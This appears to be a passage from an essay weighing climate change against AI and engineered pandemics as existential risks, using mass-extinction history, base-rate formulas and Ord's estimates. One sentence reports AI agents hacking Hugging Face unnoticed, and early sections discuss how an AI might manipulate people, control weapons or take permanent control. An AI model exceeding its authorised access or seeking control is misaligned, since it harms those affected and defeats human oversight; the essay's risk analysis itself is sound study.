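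Richards and colleagues accept that this could change, but they expect several points at which people could notice the danger and intervene. Before an AI could do without people, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, chip factories, power stations and the supply chains between them. To kill enormous numbers of people by itself, it would need control of weapons of mass destruction, and governments would have to build weapons that an AI could control. They also consider that an AI might manipulate people into helping it, and in response they propose working on the scams and misinformation that AI already makes easier.

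This is a good argument about the AI of 2023, but Ord's estimate covers a century and concerns systems that nobody has built yet. The checkpoints help only if people recognise them and are willing to stop. OpenAI realised only afterwards that its agents had hacked Hugging Face in 2026, and competition gives companies a reason to keep automating. An AI that depended on people would have a reason to keep them alive, as the four researchers say, but it could still take control of them.

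Their most interesting example is the spread of land plants in the Late Devonian, which changed the atmosphere and may have helped to kill three quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than a plant. The researchers use this to show that intelligence isn't what makes one species dangerous to another. But if they are right about the plants, the example also shows that "environmental change" and "a dangerous newcomer" can both describe the same extinction. An AI that killed people by altering the atmosphere would also leave evidence of environmental change in the rocks. Counting the extinctions that involved environmental change therefore doesn't show whether today's environmental degradation is more dangerous than a new kind of agent.

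### The appeal to the five mass extinctions

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) use the same history in *Climate Endgame* to argue for taking climate change more seriously. They note that climate change played a role in each of the five mass extinctions. They say that carbon is now entering the air and sea faster than at any time in the geological record, and that by 2100 it may pass thresholds that set off earlier mass extinctions. In the worst scenarios they cite, temperatures by the 22nd century would match those of about 50 million years ago.

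"Climate Endgame" (2022) calls for more research on the worst cases, which is reasonable given how little there is, but it doesn't claim that climate change should rank above AI. Its evidence for a mass-extinction threshold comes partly from Rothman's work on carbon, which fits past extinctions only loosely, and the worst emissions scenarios have become less likely. Still, it would be worth knowing how much danger humans would face if they did trigger a mass extinction.

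**Speed.** The end-Permian extinction killed about 96% of species in roughly 60,000 years. If the risk to each species was the same throughout, the chance that a given species died out in any one century was:

**1 − 0.04^(100 ÷ 60,000) ≈ 0.5%**

An average species would have had a 0.5% chance of dying out during a century of the worst mass extinction on record. That is about five times Ord's figure for climate change and about a sixth of his figure for engineered pandemics.

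However, the losses probably came in bursts, and people are now changing the carbon cycle faster than the Siberian eruptions did. If the same losses happened over 10,000 years, the average risk per century would be about 3%, and over 1,000 years it would be 28%. Nobody knows which of these periods, if any, would fit a future mass extinction. All the figures also assume that an extinction as severe as the end-Permian is under way, but Kaiho's worst case without a nuclear war was a loss of 23% to 33% of animal species.

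Faster change is particularly bad for species that can adapt only by evolving or by slowly moving to a new area. People can change their crops and houses within a generation, so the speed matters less for them than for trees or corals, though it could still matter a great deal for their governments and food supplies.

Humans are also far from average in the traits that affect extinction risk. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) lists a large geographic range, a large population and a varied diet as traits that protect a species, and humans have all three. Humans also have large bodies and long gaps between generations, which are sometimes associated with a higher risk. Most species that have died out in the last 500 years lived only on islands, while humans live in deserts, rainforests and the Arctic.

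Kemp and colleagues stress that people are adapted to a narrower climate than this suggests. Population density peaks where the average annual temperature is about 13 °C, and large farming societies arose only in the stable climate of the last 12,000 years. But about 30 million people already live in places where that average is above 29 °C. The narrow range is where civilisation has done best, but people can survive far outside it.

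Technology helps too, though much of it depends on trade. *No Place to Hide?*, a 2026 study of which places could best withstand disasters such as nuclear war, pandemics and huge eruptions, found that Australia did well against the widest range of them. No place was resilient against everything, and even Australia would need continued trade and cooperation. Food production is another weakness. According to *Climate Endgame*, the chance that the four leading maize regions lose more than 10% of their harvest in a given year rises from 7% with 2 °C of warming to 86% with 4 °C. Such losses could cause terrible hunger but would fall far short of killing everyone.

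The thresholds in the geological studies mark the point at which most species die out, so they don't show whether humans would be among them. About a quarter of species survived the end-Cretaceous extinction, including the ancestors of every mammal alive today. People could survive a future mass extinction if they could still grow food, but they could also die out without one. More than 99% of all species that have ever lived are extinct, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that many of them died out through gradual environmental shifts, evolutionary arms races or local competition.

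*Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* counts about 543 vertebrate species lost since 1900. At the normal rate, only about nine would have been lost even by 2050. Habitat destruction has been the most common cause of extinction on continents in recent centuries, but it is an especially poor guide to human prospects because people cleared much of that habitat to grow food for themselves.

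### What are zero past cases worth?

AI has caused no extinctions, and *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that any estimate of the threat from technology "ought to start from zero", because good forecasters begin with a base rate and the base rate for human extinction is zero. The paper admits that this is only mild comfort.

But climate change has never driven humans extinct either. If the risk from AI has to start at zero for that reason, so does the risk from warming. A critic can avoid this by counting what warming did to other species, but in fairness should then also count what other species suffered from things that resemble AI.

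Zero cases also mean much less when the record is short. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives a rule of thumb for the yearly chance of something that hasn't happened in n years:

**P = 1 ÷ (3n)**

For 200,000 years without human extinction, the formula gives a risk of about 1 in 600,000 a year. For nuclear weapons, which had existed for 77 years when Baum wrote, it gives about 1 in 230. That figure is high because 77 years is too short a period to rule out a high risk, and it doesn't show that nuclear weapons have a 1 in 230 chance of ending humanity each year. For a pathogen or an AI that nobody has built yet, n is zero and the formula gives no answer. At the start of 1945, the same method would have shown only that atomic bombs had never destroyed a city, and they destroyed two that August.

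To find a base rate for something new, forecasters have to choose a reference class, the set of past cases from which they calculate the rate, and that choice can determine the answer. The historical record is reassuring if AI is classed as a technology, but it looks much worse if AI is more like a new species. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt notes that no new technology has so far directly caused a disaster that killed 1% of humanity within a decade, and he lowers his estimate for AI for that reason.

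Freitas Groff (2023) compared several ways of choosing and combining reference classes for artificial general intelligence. The resulting estimates of the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. Estimates of the chance that it would gain control of the resources people now control were higher, from 5% to 60%. Past cases therefore give some reason for concern even without a detailed account of how AI would take over, but we can't tell from them whether the risk is larger or smaller than Ord's 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) for climate change.

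Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on such numbers. Estimates that differ more than a thousandfold give them a good case. But their argument doesn't support ranking environmental degradation first, because that ranking also depends on choosing a reference class, in this case the extinctions of other species.

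Past disasters that killed many people are at least as relevant as the extinction record, and their causes were quite different. Steinhardt found 17 that killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than a decade. Eight were famines, five were wars and four were epidemics. Disease, which rarely drives animals extinct, is a common cause of mass death in people. Bad weather helped cause many of the famines, often together with bad government, so environmental change matters here too.

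### What humanity's survival rules out

Humans have lasted long enough to rule out a high natural risk of extinction, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worked out how high it could be. They assume that the yearly risk, μ, has stayed the same. The chance of surviving for t years is then:

**P(survival) = e^(−μt)**

Setting this chance at 10% and solving for μ gives:

**μ = ln(10) ÷ t ≈ 2.3 ÷ t**

*Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old. If the yearly extinction risk, μ, had been higher than about 1 in 87,000, humans would have had less than a 10% chance of lasting this long. The limit is lower if the record starts earlier. The last column uses a much stricter test, a survival chance of one in a million.

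| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly risk at which survival has a 10% chance | The same risk per century | Yearly risk at which survival has a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils of modern humans | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Moroccan fossils of modern humans | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 1,370 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 2,550 | 1 in 43,000 |
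| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true natural risk could be far lower. The 10% is the chance that humans would have survived if the risk were that high, not the chance that the risk is that high.

Ord estimates the total natural risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, just below the upper limit implied by the record of the whole genus *Homo*. The record of *Homo sapiens* alone would allow a risk as high as 1 in 870, slightly more than his estimate for climate change. Showing that natural risks are smaller than his climate estimate therefore requires either counting earlier human species as part of the same record or using other evidence.

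After a correction for gaps in the fossils, the median human species or close relative lasted about 970,000 years, which corresponds to an extinction risk of very roughly 1 in 10,000 per century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also count 18 mass extinctions of all sizes in 541 million years. Even if each would have killed all humans, the risk from another natural one would be only about 1 in 300,000 per century. Mass extinctions show what a changed environment can do, but natural ones are so rare that someone who fears another soon has to argue that people are causing it.

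One objection to this method is that if humans had died out, nobody would be here to do the calculation, so a long record of survival might reflect good luck rather than low risk.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by supposing that some further step, such as developing language or science, had to happen before anyone could study the record. In their simplest model, where that step happens by chance, the limits rise by less than a factor of two. If the risk were very high, most of the few lucky survivors would have developed science quickly and would look back on a short history, so a long history is still evidence of a low risk.

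The calculation fails if science had to take almost exactly 200,000 years to develop, because then every surviving observer would see a record that long, whatever the risk. The three researchers find this implausible. Some people in Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, but they became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing doesn't seem to have been fixed.

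Humanity's long survival also casts doubt on a pattern in Steinhardt's list of disasters. Since 1500, disasters have killed at least 1% of people about twice a century and 10% about once every five centuries. If each tenfold increase in deaths continued to make a disaster ten times rarer, extinction would come about once every 5,000 years, and humans would have had essentially no chance of surviving for 200,000 years. Either killing the last survivors is much harder than the pattern implies, or the pattern applies only to the crowded, connected world of recent centuries.

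### What the long record leaves out

Baum accepts that asteroids and eruptions are about as frequent as they used to be, but he thinks people have changed too much for 200,000 years of survival to be much evidence of how modern civilisation would fare. Solar storms did no harm to people without electricity. One disrupted the telegraph in 1859, and a similar storm today could damage power grids and satellites. A disease that once killed an isolated group without leaving a trace might now spread worldwide. Manheim (2018), in *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk*, likewise thinks the risk of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than history suggests.

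Baum's objection is strongest for the collapse of civilisation. Civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old, so by his formula its survival is consistent with a yearly risk 20 times as high as 200,000 years of human survival would allow. The present global economy is so recent that its survival shows very little about the risk of collapse. He also describes a future in which nobody knows how to do subsistence farming, so people die out after a collapse that leaves them no other way to live. That is possible in principle, but a great many people still farm this way.

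It is less convincing as an argument that natural hazards are likely to cause extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that for a natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions would have to multiply the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the limit for the genus is right. Most of the danger would then come from modern conditions. Baum himself agrees that luck alone is unlikely to explain why earlier humans survived.

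The limit on natural risk doesn't apply to human-caused warming. According to Kemp and colleagues, the Earth has not stayed more than 2 °C above its pre-industrial temperature for any long period in the last 2.6 million years. The genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old, so it has never lived in such a world for long. *Homo sapiens* has lived in only two of the warm periods between ice ages, including the present one. Current policies are leading to about 2.8 °C of warming.

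Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude human-caused climate change from their calculation for this reason, and think it could pose an existential risk if warming is much worse than expected. They mention an old suggestion that warming had a 1% chance of reaching 20 °C, though even 6 °C looks unlikely on more recent estimates.

In *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum (2024) treats the lack of a precedent as a reason to worry more. When the severity of the damage is unknown, the range of possible outcomes is wide, and more of it is likely to lie beyond whatever threshold counts as a catastrophe. Baum thinks 20 °C of warming could plausibly cause a global catastrophe even if some coasts and high altitudes stayed cool enough for people to tolerate. This is a fair reason not to treat climate change as harmless, but the effects of advanced AI and engineered pathogens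 are at least as uncertain, so the same reasoning raises estimates of those risks too.

Humanity's survival is good evidence that human-made risks could be larger than natural ones. It does not show which human-made risk is the largest, because climate change, engineered pathogens and AI are all too new.

### Humans as the dangerous newcomer

Steinhardt reads the history of extinctions almost the opposite way from the critics. He agrees that natural disasters and climate change caused most of the mass extinctions, but he finds a second common cause, the arrival of a species that existing ones have had no chance to adapt to. Such a species is much more dangerous if it doesn't need its victims to survive.

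Most predators and diseases need their victims and so seldom wipe them out, and prey usually have time to evolve better defences. A disease is more likely to cause an extinction if it can survive for a long time outside a host, or live in another species that it doesn't kill, as the Christmas Island parasite could in black rats.

Early humans didn't depend on any single kind of prey, and Steinhardt adds that they could live almost anywhere, cooperate and use tools. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a forum post by a user called kpurens, directly compares them with AI. Large animals in the Americas had survived many earlier changes in climate without major losses, then disappeared soon after people arrived. Kpurens concludes that intelligent agents can cause rapid extinctions, especially of species that compete with them.

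A reader who commented on the post added that humans are the only survivors among perhaps a dozen upright, social, human-like species, and that they eliminated the others. The evidence that humans eliminated them is much weaker, since nobody knows exactly why even the Neanderthals died out. Richards and colleagues know of no species except humans that has driven a less intelligent one extinct. The record of intelligent newcomers therefore covers only one species, and it is hard to say how much of the damage came from human intelligence and how much from a varied diet or the rats on ships.

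Steinhardt thinks AI shares several of the traits that made people dangerous. It can copy itself and adapt quickly to new information. He suggests that developers could train AI systems to cooperate in groups of any size, whereas people evolved to cooperate in groups of about 150. He also thinks AI might help prevent famines and reduce political unrest. On balance, he thought a disaster that kills 10% of humanity had about a 5% chance in the next 25 years without AI, and that AI would add another 10 percentage points. The extra 10 points are his personal estimate, and most disasters of that size would leave billions of survivors.

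AI so far lacks one of the most important traits on Steinhardt's list, because it can't survive without people. On this point, he and the researchers who wrote in Noema agree more than their conclusions suggest. An AI that needs people to make its chips is like a predator with only one kind of prey. The comparison with early humans would become much stronger if robots and software ever ran the whole supply chain, which is the change Richards and colleagues want people to watch for.

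The history also gives Kpurens some hope that people and AI can adapt to each other, as people and Africa's large animals did. But the African animals had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt, while AI changes from one year to the next. The post's other hopeful example is the dog, which has benefited greatly from its partnership with people. Dogs don't decide what happens to them, though, and a similar arrangement with AI could be the permanent loss of control that Ord fears.

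### What the record supports for each hazard

Past extinctions are good evidence that large, rapid warming can devastate life. They justify more research on extreme warming and make it unwise to assume that humans would be safe in a climate our genus has never experienced. But most of the species that died out had much smaller ranges than humans and far less ability to change how they lived, so these extinctions are weak evidence that warming would kill every human and give no reason to rank climate change above AI.

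The extinction of one species can cause the extinction of others. When the largest plant-eaters of the ice age disappeared, forests grew back and changed the habitat for everything else. Steinhardt thinks similar effects could eventually harm people but are probably too slow to be an immediate threat. No known human population crash looks like a good model for human extinction through biodiversity loss.

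Disease has killed off few species, which supports a low estimate of the extinction risk from natural pandemics but is much weaker evidence about a pathogen designed to kill. The closest precedents are diseases that could survive without the species they were killing. The history of extinctions therefore supports fears about something like mirror bacteria, which might live freely in soil and water, more than fears about a virus that only people can carry.

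No past extinction is similar enough to the case of AI to give a useful probability. The spread of early humans shows that a capable newcomer can wipe out species that had survived many changes of climate, which is a reason to take the risk from AI seriously. But early humans could feed themselves wherever they went, whereas today's AI depends on people for everything. How much weight the comparison deserves depends on whether that dependence lasts, which we can't learn from fossils.

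## Do indirect effects and combined disasters change the ranking?

Ord's figure for climate change covers only direct risk, and Kemp thinks Ord gives the indirect effects too little attention. Whether they change the ranking depends on how large they are and on how one counts a catastrophe with two causes.

### Counting a catastrophe with two causes

People who list hazards separately usually classify each catastrophe by its immediate cause. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 10% chance of nuclear war this century and that 1% of such wars would end humanity, so the risk of extinction from nuclear war is 0.10%. Then suppose that warming raises the chance of war to 15%, because failed harvests and water disputes lead to conflict between countries. The extinction risk rises to 0.15%. Warming causes the additional 0.05 percentage points, but they would usually be listed under nuclear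 war.

| Method of counting | Nuclear war | Warming | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| By immediate cause | 0.15% | 0% | 0.15% |
| Extra risk moved to warming | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Risk that would vanish without the hazard | 0.15% | 0.05% | 0.20% |

Counting risk by its immediate cause, as Ord does, puts the whole 0.15% under nuclear war, including the 0.05 percentage points that depend on warming. Moving those points to warming divides the same total differently. Someone deciding what to work on would learn more from estimating how much risk would disappear without each hazard. But those estimates add up to more than the total risk, because removing either warming or nuclear weapons would eliminate the 0.05 points, so they are counted twice.

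If Ord allowed for the warming that will probably occur when he put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%, his total risk estimate already includes the wars that warming helps to start, and only the division between hazards is misleading. If he assumed a stable climate instead, his total is also too low.

Warming could also make a nuclear war harder to survive. Suppose it doubles the share of nuclear wars that end humanity, from 1% to 2%. This alone would add 0.10 percentage points to the original 0.10% risk, and more frequent wars alone would add 0.05. Together, they would raise the risk to 15% × 2% = 0.30%, an increase of 0.20 points. Adding the two separate effects would miss a quarter of that increase. Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues make the general point that researchers usually study AI, biotechnology, climate change and nuclear war one at a time, although these dangers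 can interact.

### The routes in *Climate Endgame*

The best-known attempt to set out the indirect dangers of warming is *Climate Endgame*. Besides the precedents from past mass extinctions, Kemp and colleagues describe four ways in which climate change might contribute to a global catastrophe:

- It could start or worsen international conflicts.
- It could help infectious diseases to spread, and to pass from animals to people.
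- Economic damage, lost land and shortages of food and water could strike together, so that many countries and systems fail at about the same time. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 spread in this way.
- It could leave people unable to recover from some other disaster, such as a nuclear war.

"Climate Endgame" supports the worry about conflict with a map. On a medium-high path for emissions and population, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by around 2070. Many of these places are in countries that are already unstable. The map also marks the capitals of nuclear-armed states and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. It is useful for seeing where these dangers might coincide, but it can't show that heat would cause a war, and it combines heat projected for around 2070 with a measure of how unstable countries are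 today.

According to Kemp, studies suggest that climate change can trigger or worsen conflict where government is weak or ethnic groups are already divided, but nobody knows how this would change at higher temperatures. These conditions seem more typical of civil wars than of wars between nuclear powers, which would be far more likely to threaten humanity as a whole.

Kemp also describes the Maya city-state of Caracol, which went through two similar droughts. It survived one with few signs of breakdown. The other coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis, when war and inequality were already destabilizing the city. Kemp takes this to show that the state of a society matters as much as the hazard. This overlap also makes it hard to say how much of the crisis the drought caused, and estimating climate change's share of a future war would be hard for the same reason.

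*Climate Endgame* proposes four lines of research. The first is how the Earth would behave in the long run under extreme warming. The second is how warming could kill or sicken very large numbers of people, most likely through famine, extreme weather, conflict and diseases carried by animals such as mosquitoes. The third is what makes societies fragile. The fourth combines all this with other dangers in an "integrated catastrophe assessment". For example, researchers could test existing models of the world economy against a standard set of disasters, including harmful reactions such as bans on food exports.

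Kemp and colleagues also wanted the IPCC to write a special report on catastrophic climate change. The panel had published fourteen special reports by 2022, none on this subject. A review of 2,143 papers on climate and health found that only 189, or 9%, had a section on more extreme effects or on wider crises such as famine and war. *Climate Endgame* gives no probability for any of its routes, and the research it proposes would produce only rough estimates.

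### Do scientists neglect extreme scenarios or overuse them?

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that scientists should study catastrophes, but they think the field already spends too much effort on implausible ones. The highest-emission scenarios make up roughly half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on the effects of warming. Burgess and his colleagues also reject the emissions path behind the estimate of 2 billion people in extreme heat, because it assumes that the world has no climate policy and still depends heavily on coal in 2100.

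On the highest emissions path considered plausible, the world warms by 2.1 to 3.5 °C by 2100. Economists' projections of the resulting damage range from about 2% to 15% of world income. Even on pessimistic assumptions about growth, the average person in most countries would be more than twice as rich in 2100 as today.

Exaggerated warnings may also do harm. Fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s helped bring about forced sterilisation in several countries and China's one-child policy. In a recent international survey of young people, 45% said that thoughts about climate change were harming their daily lives.

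Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answer that counting scenarios is a poor way to measure how much research there is on catastrophes. This seems right. A scientist can put very high emissions into a model of wheat yields without asking whether the lost wheat would lead to a war, so high-emission scenarios can be common in the literature while studies of social breakdown remain rare. The reply concedes that such high emissions look unlikely, but points out that the same temperatures could occur if the climate responds more strongly than expected or if people keep emitting for longer.

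Its main argument is that a catastrophe doesn't require extreme warming. The danger depends on emissions, the response of the climate, the damage that follows, the fragility of societies and the way people react. If each of these five layers has a 99% chance of not going catastrophically wrong, and they are independent, the chance that at least one does is:

**1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%**

The 99% is an illustrative assumption, and the 4.9% result depends heavily on treating one failure as enough for a catastrophe. Very high emissions, for example, are a catastrophe only if they also cause great damage. If all five layers had to fail, and were still independent, the chance would be one in ten billion. As the reply says, the layers are not independent. A failure in one probably makes the others more likely to fail, so the true chance should lie between these two figures. The 4.9% is also the chance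 of any climate catastrophe, not just an existential one. If one in a hundred climate catastrophes ended humanity's potential, the existential risk would be about 0.05%, half of Ord's figure for direct risk.

Burgess and colleagues' figures for economic damage suggest that the indirect risk is small. Losing even 15% of income in a much richer world seems unlikely to push great powers into a nuclear war. But averages are a poor guide to this risk, since a sudden harvest failure in two nuclear-armed neighbours could be very dangerous while having little effect on world income in 2100. The reply similarly argues that the economic models have well-known flaws and that climate policy should work more like insurance against the worst outcomes.

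### From hunger to collapse

Researchers have studied one indirect route, through food, in some detail. Kemp thinks that perhaps the best work so far on these chains of events is a review of studies on climate change, hunger and the causes of societal collapse. The reviewers searched about 3,000 publications for studies that used data from 1990 onwards and kept 41, of which 20 dealt with deaths in conflict, 12 with emigration and 9 with starvation.

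A single diagram combines the results, with 39 factors and 105 links. Extreme weather damages crops, which makes food scarcer and more expensive. Some people starve, some fight and some leave. Those who leave put pressure on food supplies and public services elsewhere, which can lead to unrest there. Conflict and unrest weaken governments, and weak governments are worse at preventing hunger, so the process can reinforce itself.

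The reviewers found no study that followed the chain to the collapse of a modern society, because no such collapse has happened under their definition. Scientists know fairly well how little food a person can survive on, but not how much hunger would start a war or make a large part of a population leave. The evidence is therefore best for the early steps and doesn't extend to an existential catastrophe. The reviewers also chose studies because they examined this route, so the number of studies behind a link reflects how much attention it has had rather than how strong it is.

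### A more fragile world

Arnscheidt et al. (2025) apply the same reasoning to every hazard. They think lists of existential risks confuse a hazard with the risk it poses, which also depends on how vulnerable the world is and how far the damage spreads. For example, when a single container ship, the *Ever Given*, blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, the damage spread well beyond the canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade.

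Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that the world has become more vulnerable to very large shocks because countries depend more on each other and rely on fewer crops and suppliers, and because most people now need advanced technology to stay alive. Trade makes small shocks easier to absorb, because one region can cover another's bad harvest, but it also lets a large failure spread. Arnscheidt borrows the image of a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each ladder much less likely to fall, but if any fall, they all fall at once.

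Arnscheidt and his co-authors also suggest that after a collapse, a group of survivors could be large enough to avoid inbreeding but too small to cooperate well, and so slowly die out. If so, a disaster could lead to extinction even though much of the Earth remained habitable. This is a gap in the argument that some people would always survive somewhere. But the idea is speculative, as they acknowledge, and people have lived in small bands for most of their history.

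A fragile world raises the risk from several hazards at once, so fragility alone does not move climate change up the ranking. If the food trade is easy to disrupt, warming does more damage, but so would an engineered pandemic that kept farmers and lorry drivers at home, or a cyberattack by an AI. Climate change would pass the other hazards only if fragility raised its risk by much more than theirs, and Arnscheidt's framework contains no numbers that could show this.

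### How large would the indirect effects have to be?

Ord's own numbers show what a reversal would take. The gap between engineered pandemics and the direct risk from climate change is:

**3.33% − 0.10% ≈ 3.2 percentage points**

To match engineered pandemics in Ord's estimates, climate change would have to contribute about 3.2 percentage points of existential risk indirectly, roughly a fifth of his total of 1 in 6. To match unaligned AI, it would have to contribute 9.9 points, or about three fifths of the total.

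Very little of the 3.2 points could come from the hazards people usually connect with warming. Nuclear war, natural pandemics and other environmental damage add up to only 0.21% in Ord's table, so warming would still be about 3 points short even if it were responsible for all three. The rest would have to come from the risks Ord considers large: AI, engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and a mixed group that includes dystopian regimes. If warming has little effect on whether people lose control of AI, it would have to be responsible for about 36% of the risk from everything else.

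Warming could most plausibly affect so many risks at once by causing war between great powers, which could lead frightened governments to build biological weapons or rush out unsafe AI. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that such wars effectively pose more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century. If the true figure is not far above one point, warming would contribute only about a third of the risk it would need to change the ranking, even if it caused every great-power war.

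If warming were responsible for a tenth of the risk Ord assigns to great-power war, which is a more believable share, it would contribute about 0.1 percentage points and double his figure for climate change. Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk is lower, at around 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get it above 1 in 1,000. His best guess looks too low if Ord is right about war, because warming would then account for only about a thousandth of the danger from great-power conflict.

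The indirect risk could also grow while the direct risk shrinks. Ord thought in 2024 that the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia invaded Ukraine. In the invented example, warming raised the chance of war by half. If the chance without warming were 20% instead of 10%, the same proportional increase would add 0.10 points to the risk instead of 0.05.

The calculation depends on Ord's estimates. If the true risk from engineered pandemics were a third of his figure and the direct risk from climate change three times his figure, the gap would be only 0.8 percentage points, and great-power war alone could close it. The case for ranking engineered pathogens above climate change is even weaker on the superforecasters' estimates from the 2022 tournament. They thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, so warming would match engineered pathogens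 if it were responsible for about a seventh of the nuclear risk. Warming could not match AI in the same way, because the superforecasters thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

### AI is a risk factor too

If the risk from climate change includes the wars and pandemics it makes more likely, the risks from other hazards should include their indirect effects too. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes how AI could raise other existential risks even if it never becomes as capable as a person.

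AI could add to other risks indirectly, in several of the same ways that critics of the ranking describe for warming. Countries that compete over AI may trust each other less, which makes nuclear war more likely and gives them a reason to develop biological weapons. AI systems that choose what people see on social media can spread false claims about vaccines or the climate, weakening the response to a pandemic or to warming. AI might also help someone design a pathogen. Automated surveillance could keep a repressive government in power indefinitely, which Ord would count as an existential catastrophe. AI also uses a great deal of electricity, so counting indirect effects would attribute some of the risk from climate change to AI.

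These effects could easily be larger than those of warming. If AI were responsible for a tenth of the risk from engineered pandemics, that alone would add 0.33 percentage points to its total, more than three times Ord's estimate of the direct risk from climate change. The estimate for engineered pathogens would rise too, since a terrible pandemic could set off a war or a collapse of trade. Counting indirect effects for every hazard might therefore widen the gap between climate change and the highest-ranked risks.

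Critics of the ranking have one good reply, which is that the indirect effects of warming are almost all harmful, whereas AI might also help people develop vaccines, cut emissions or detect an attack. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen accept that AI could help a great deal, but don't try to work out whether its overall effect is good or bad. On Ord's numbers, though, these benefits could not bring AI down to the level of climate change. All the other risks in his table add up to about 9%, so even an AI that removed every one of them would prevent less risk than the 10% he attributes to unaligned AI.

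## Does the ranking depend on what counts as the worst outcome?

Every figure in Ord's table is the chance that a hazard will lead to the same outcome, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Someone who thinks a different outcome would be worse could accept all of his facts about AI and the climate and still rank the hazards differently.

### Whose idea of potential?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the word "potential" brings in a vision of the future they call techno-utopian. This vision combines total utilitarianism (the view that the more happy people there are, the better), transhumanism (the hope that technology will take people beyond the limits of human biology), and strong longtermism (the view that protecting this enormous future can matter more than helping people alive today).

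Few people hold all three beliefs. In a survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and total utilitarians are only a fraction of that group. Of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association who answered a 2007 survey, 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view can be right, but they think it is risky to rely on one unusual view to decide which dangers to humanity count.

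Ord tries to avoid the problem by leaving "potential" open. He wants humanity to first reduce existential risk to a low level, then hold a "Long Reflection" on what future to aim for. Kemp sees a paradox in this, because people would have to protect their potential before they had decided what it was.

The paradox is not much of a problem for extinction. If everyone died, neither people who want a galaxy full of digital minds nor people who want small farming villages would get what they want. Cremer and Kemp concede that most people would probably agree on avoiding extinction. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom they cite, thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it would cause, which doesn't require a theory of humanity's potential.

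Disagreement about what counts as the worst outcome is a much bigger problem for outcomes that people survive than for extinction. Cremer and Kemp ask why a permanent return to life without farming should count as a catastrophe for someone who values virtue, freedom or equality more than technology. One answer is that billions of people would die in the process. Those deaths are an excellent reason to fear a collapse, but they don't explain why it matters so much whether the collapse is permanent.

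Counting only extinction wouldn't move climate change up the ranking, because Ord's figure for it would fall once permanent collapse was left out. His figure for AI would fall too, since it includes futures in which people live on under AI control. Deciding whether a comfortable but powerless humanity has lost its potential, under Ord's definition, requires some view of what people should want. But AI still came first when forecasters in the tournament estimated the risk of extinction alone.

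### Technological maturity

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom counts any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. He defines maturity as the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Humanity could fail to reach it by dying out, collapsing without recovering, or levelling off at a lower stage. He also counts reaching maturity in a badly flawed form, or reaching it and then being ruined.

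On this reading, a peaceful and equal society that lasted a billion years without major technical progress would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a nuclear war that killed everyone next year. Bostrom can put both in one category without holding that they are equally bad, but Cremer and Kemp are surely right that most people would find the grouping strange.

Kemp applies Bostrom's definition to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome. In the report's computer model, unchecked growth in population and the economy always ended in collapse. If the model is right, such growth leads to catastrophe. But if people avoid the collapse by limiting growth for good, they may never reach technological maturity, which the definition also counts as an existential catastrophe.

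This follows only if the limit is permanent and stops technology from improving. A society could hold its use of energy and materials steady for centuries while its science slowly advanced. Even a delay of a thousand years is short compared with a future of a billion years, so the definition gives no strong reason to oppose environmental limits that later generations could lift.

The history of existential-risk research may explain why researchers noticed some hazards so early. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace the field to transhumanists who were excited about new technologies in the 1990s and gradually saw their dangers. Gene editing might slow ageing, for example, but it might also help someone build a deadly pathogen. People with high hopes for a technology may overestimate its power to do harm as well as good. Or they may just have been the first to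 think hard about it, so we can't judge from their motives whether their estimates are too high.

### Whose losses?

Bostrom's original scheme classes the genocide of one people as "local" and therefore not existential. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, attacks this as callous. It quotes the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who writes that Indigenous peoples have already endured the hardships others most dread from the climate crisis, including ecosystem collapse and forced relocation.

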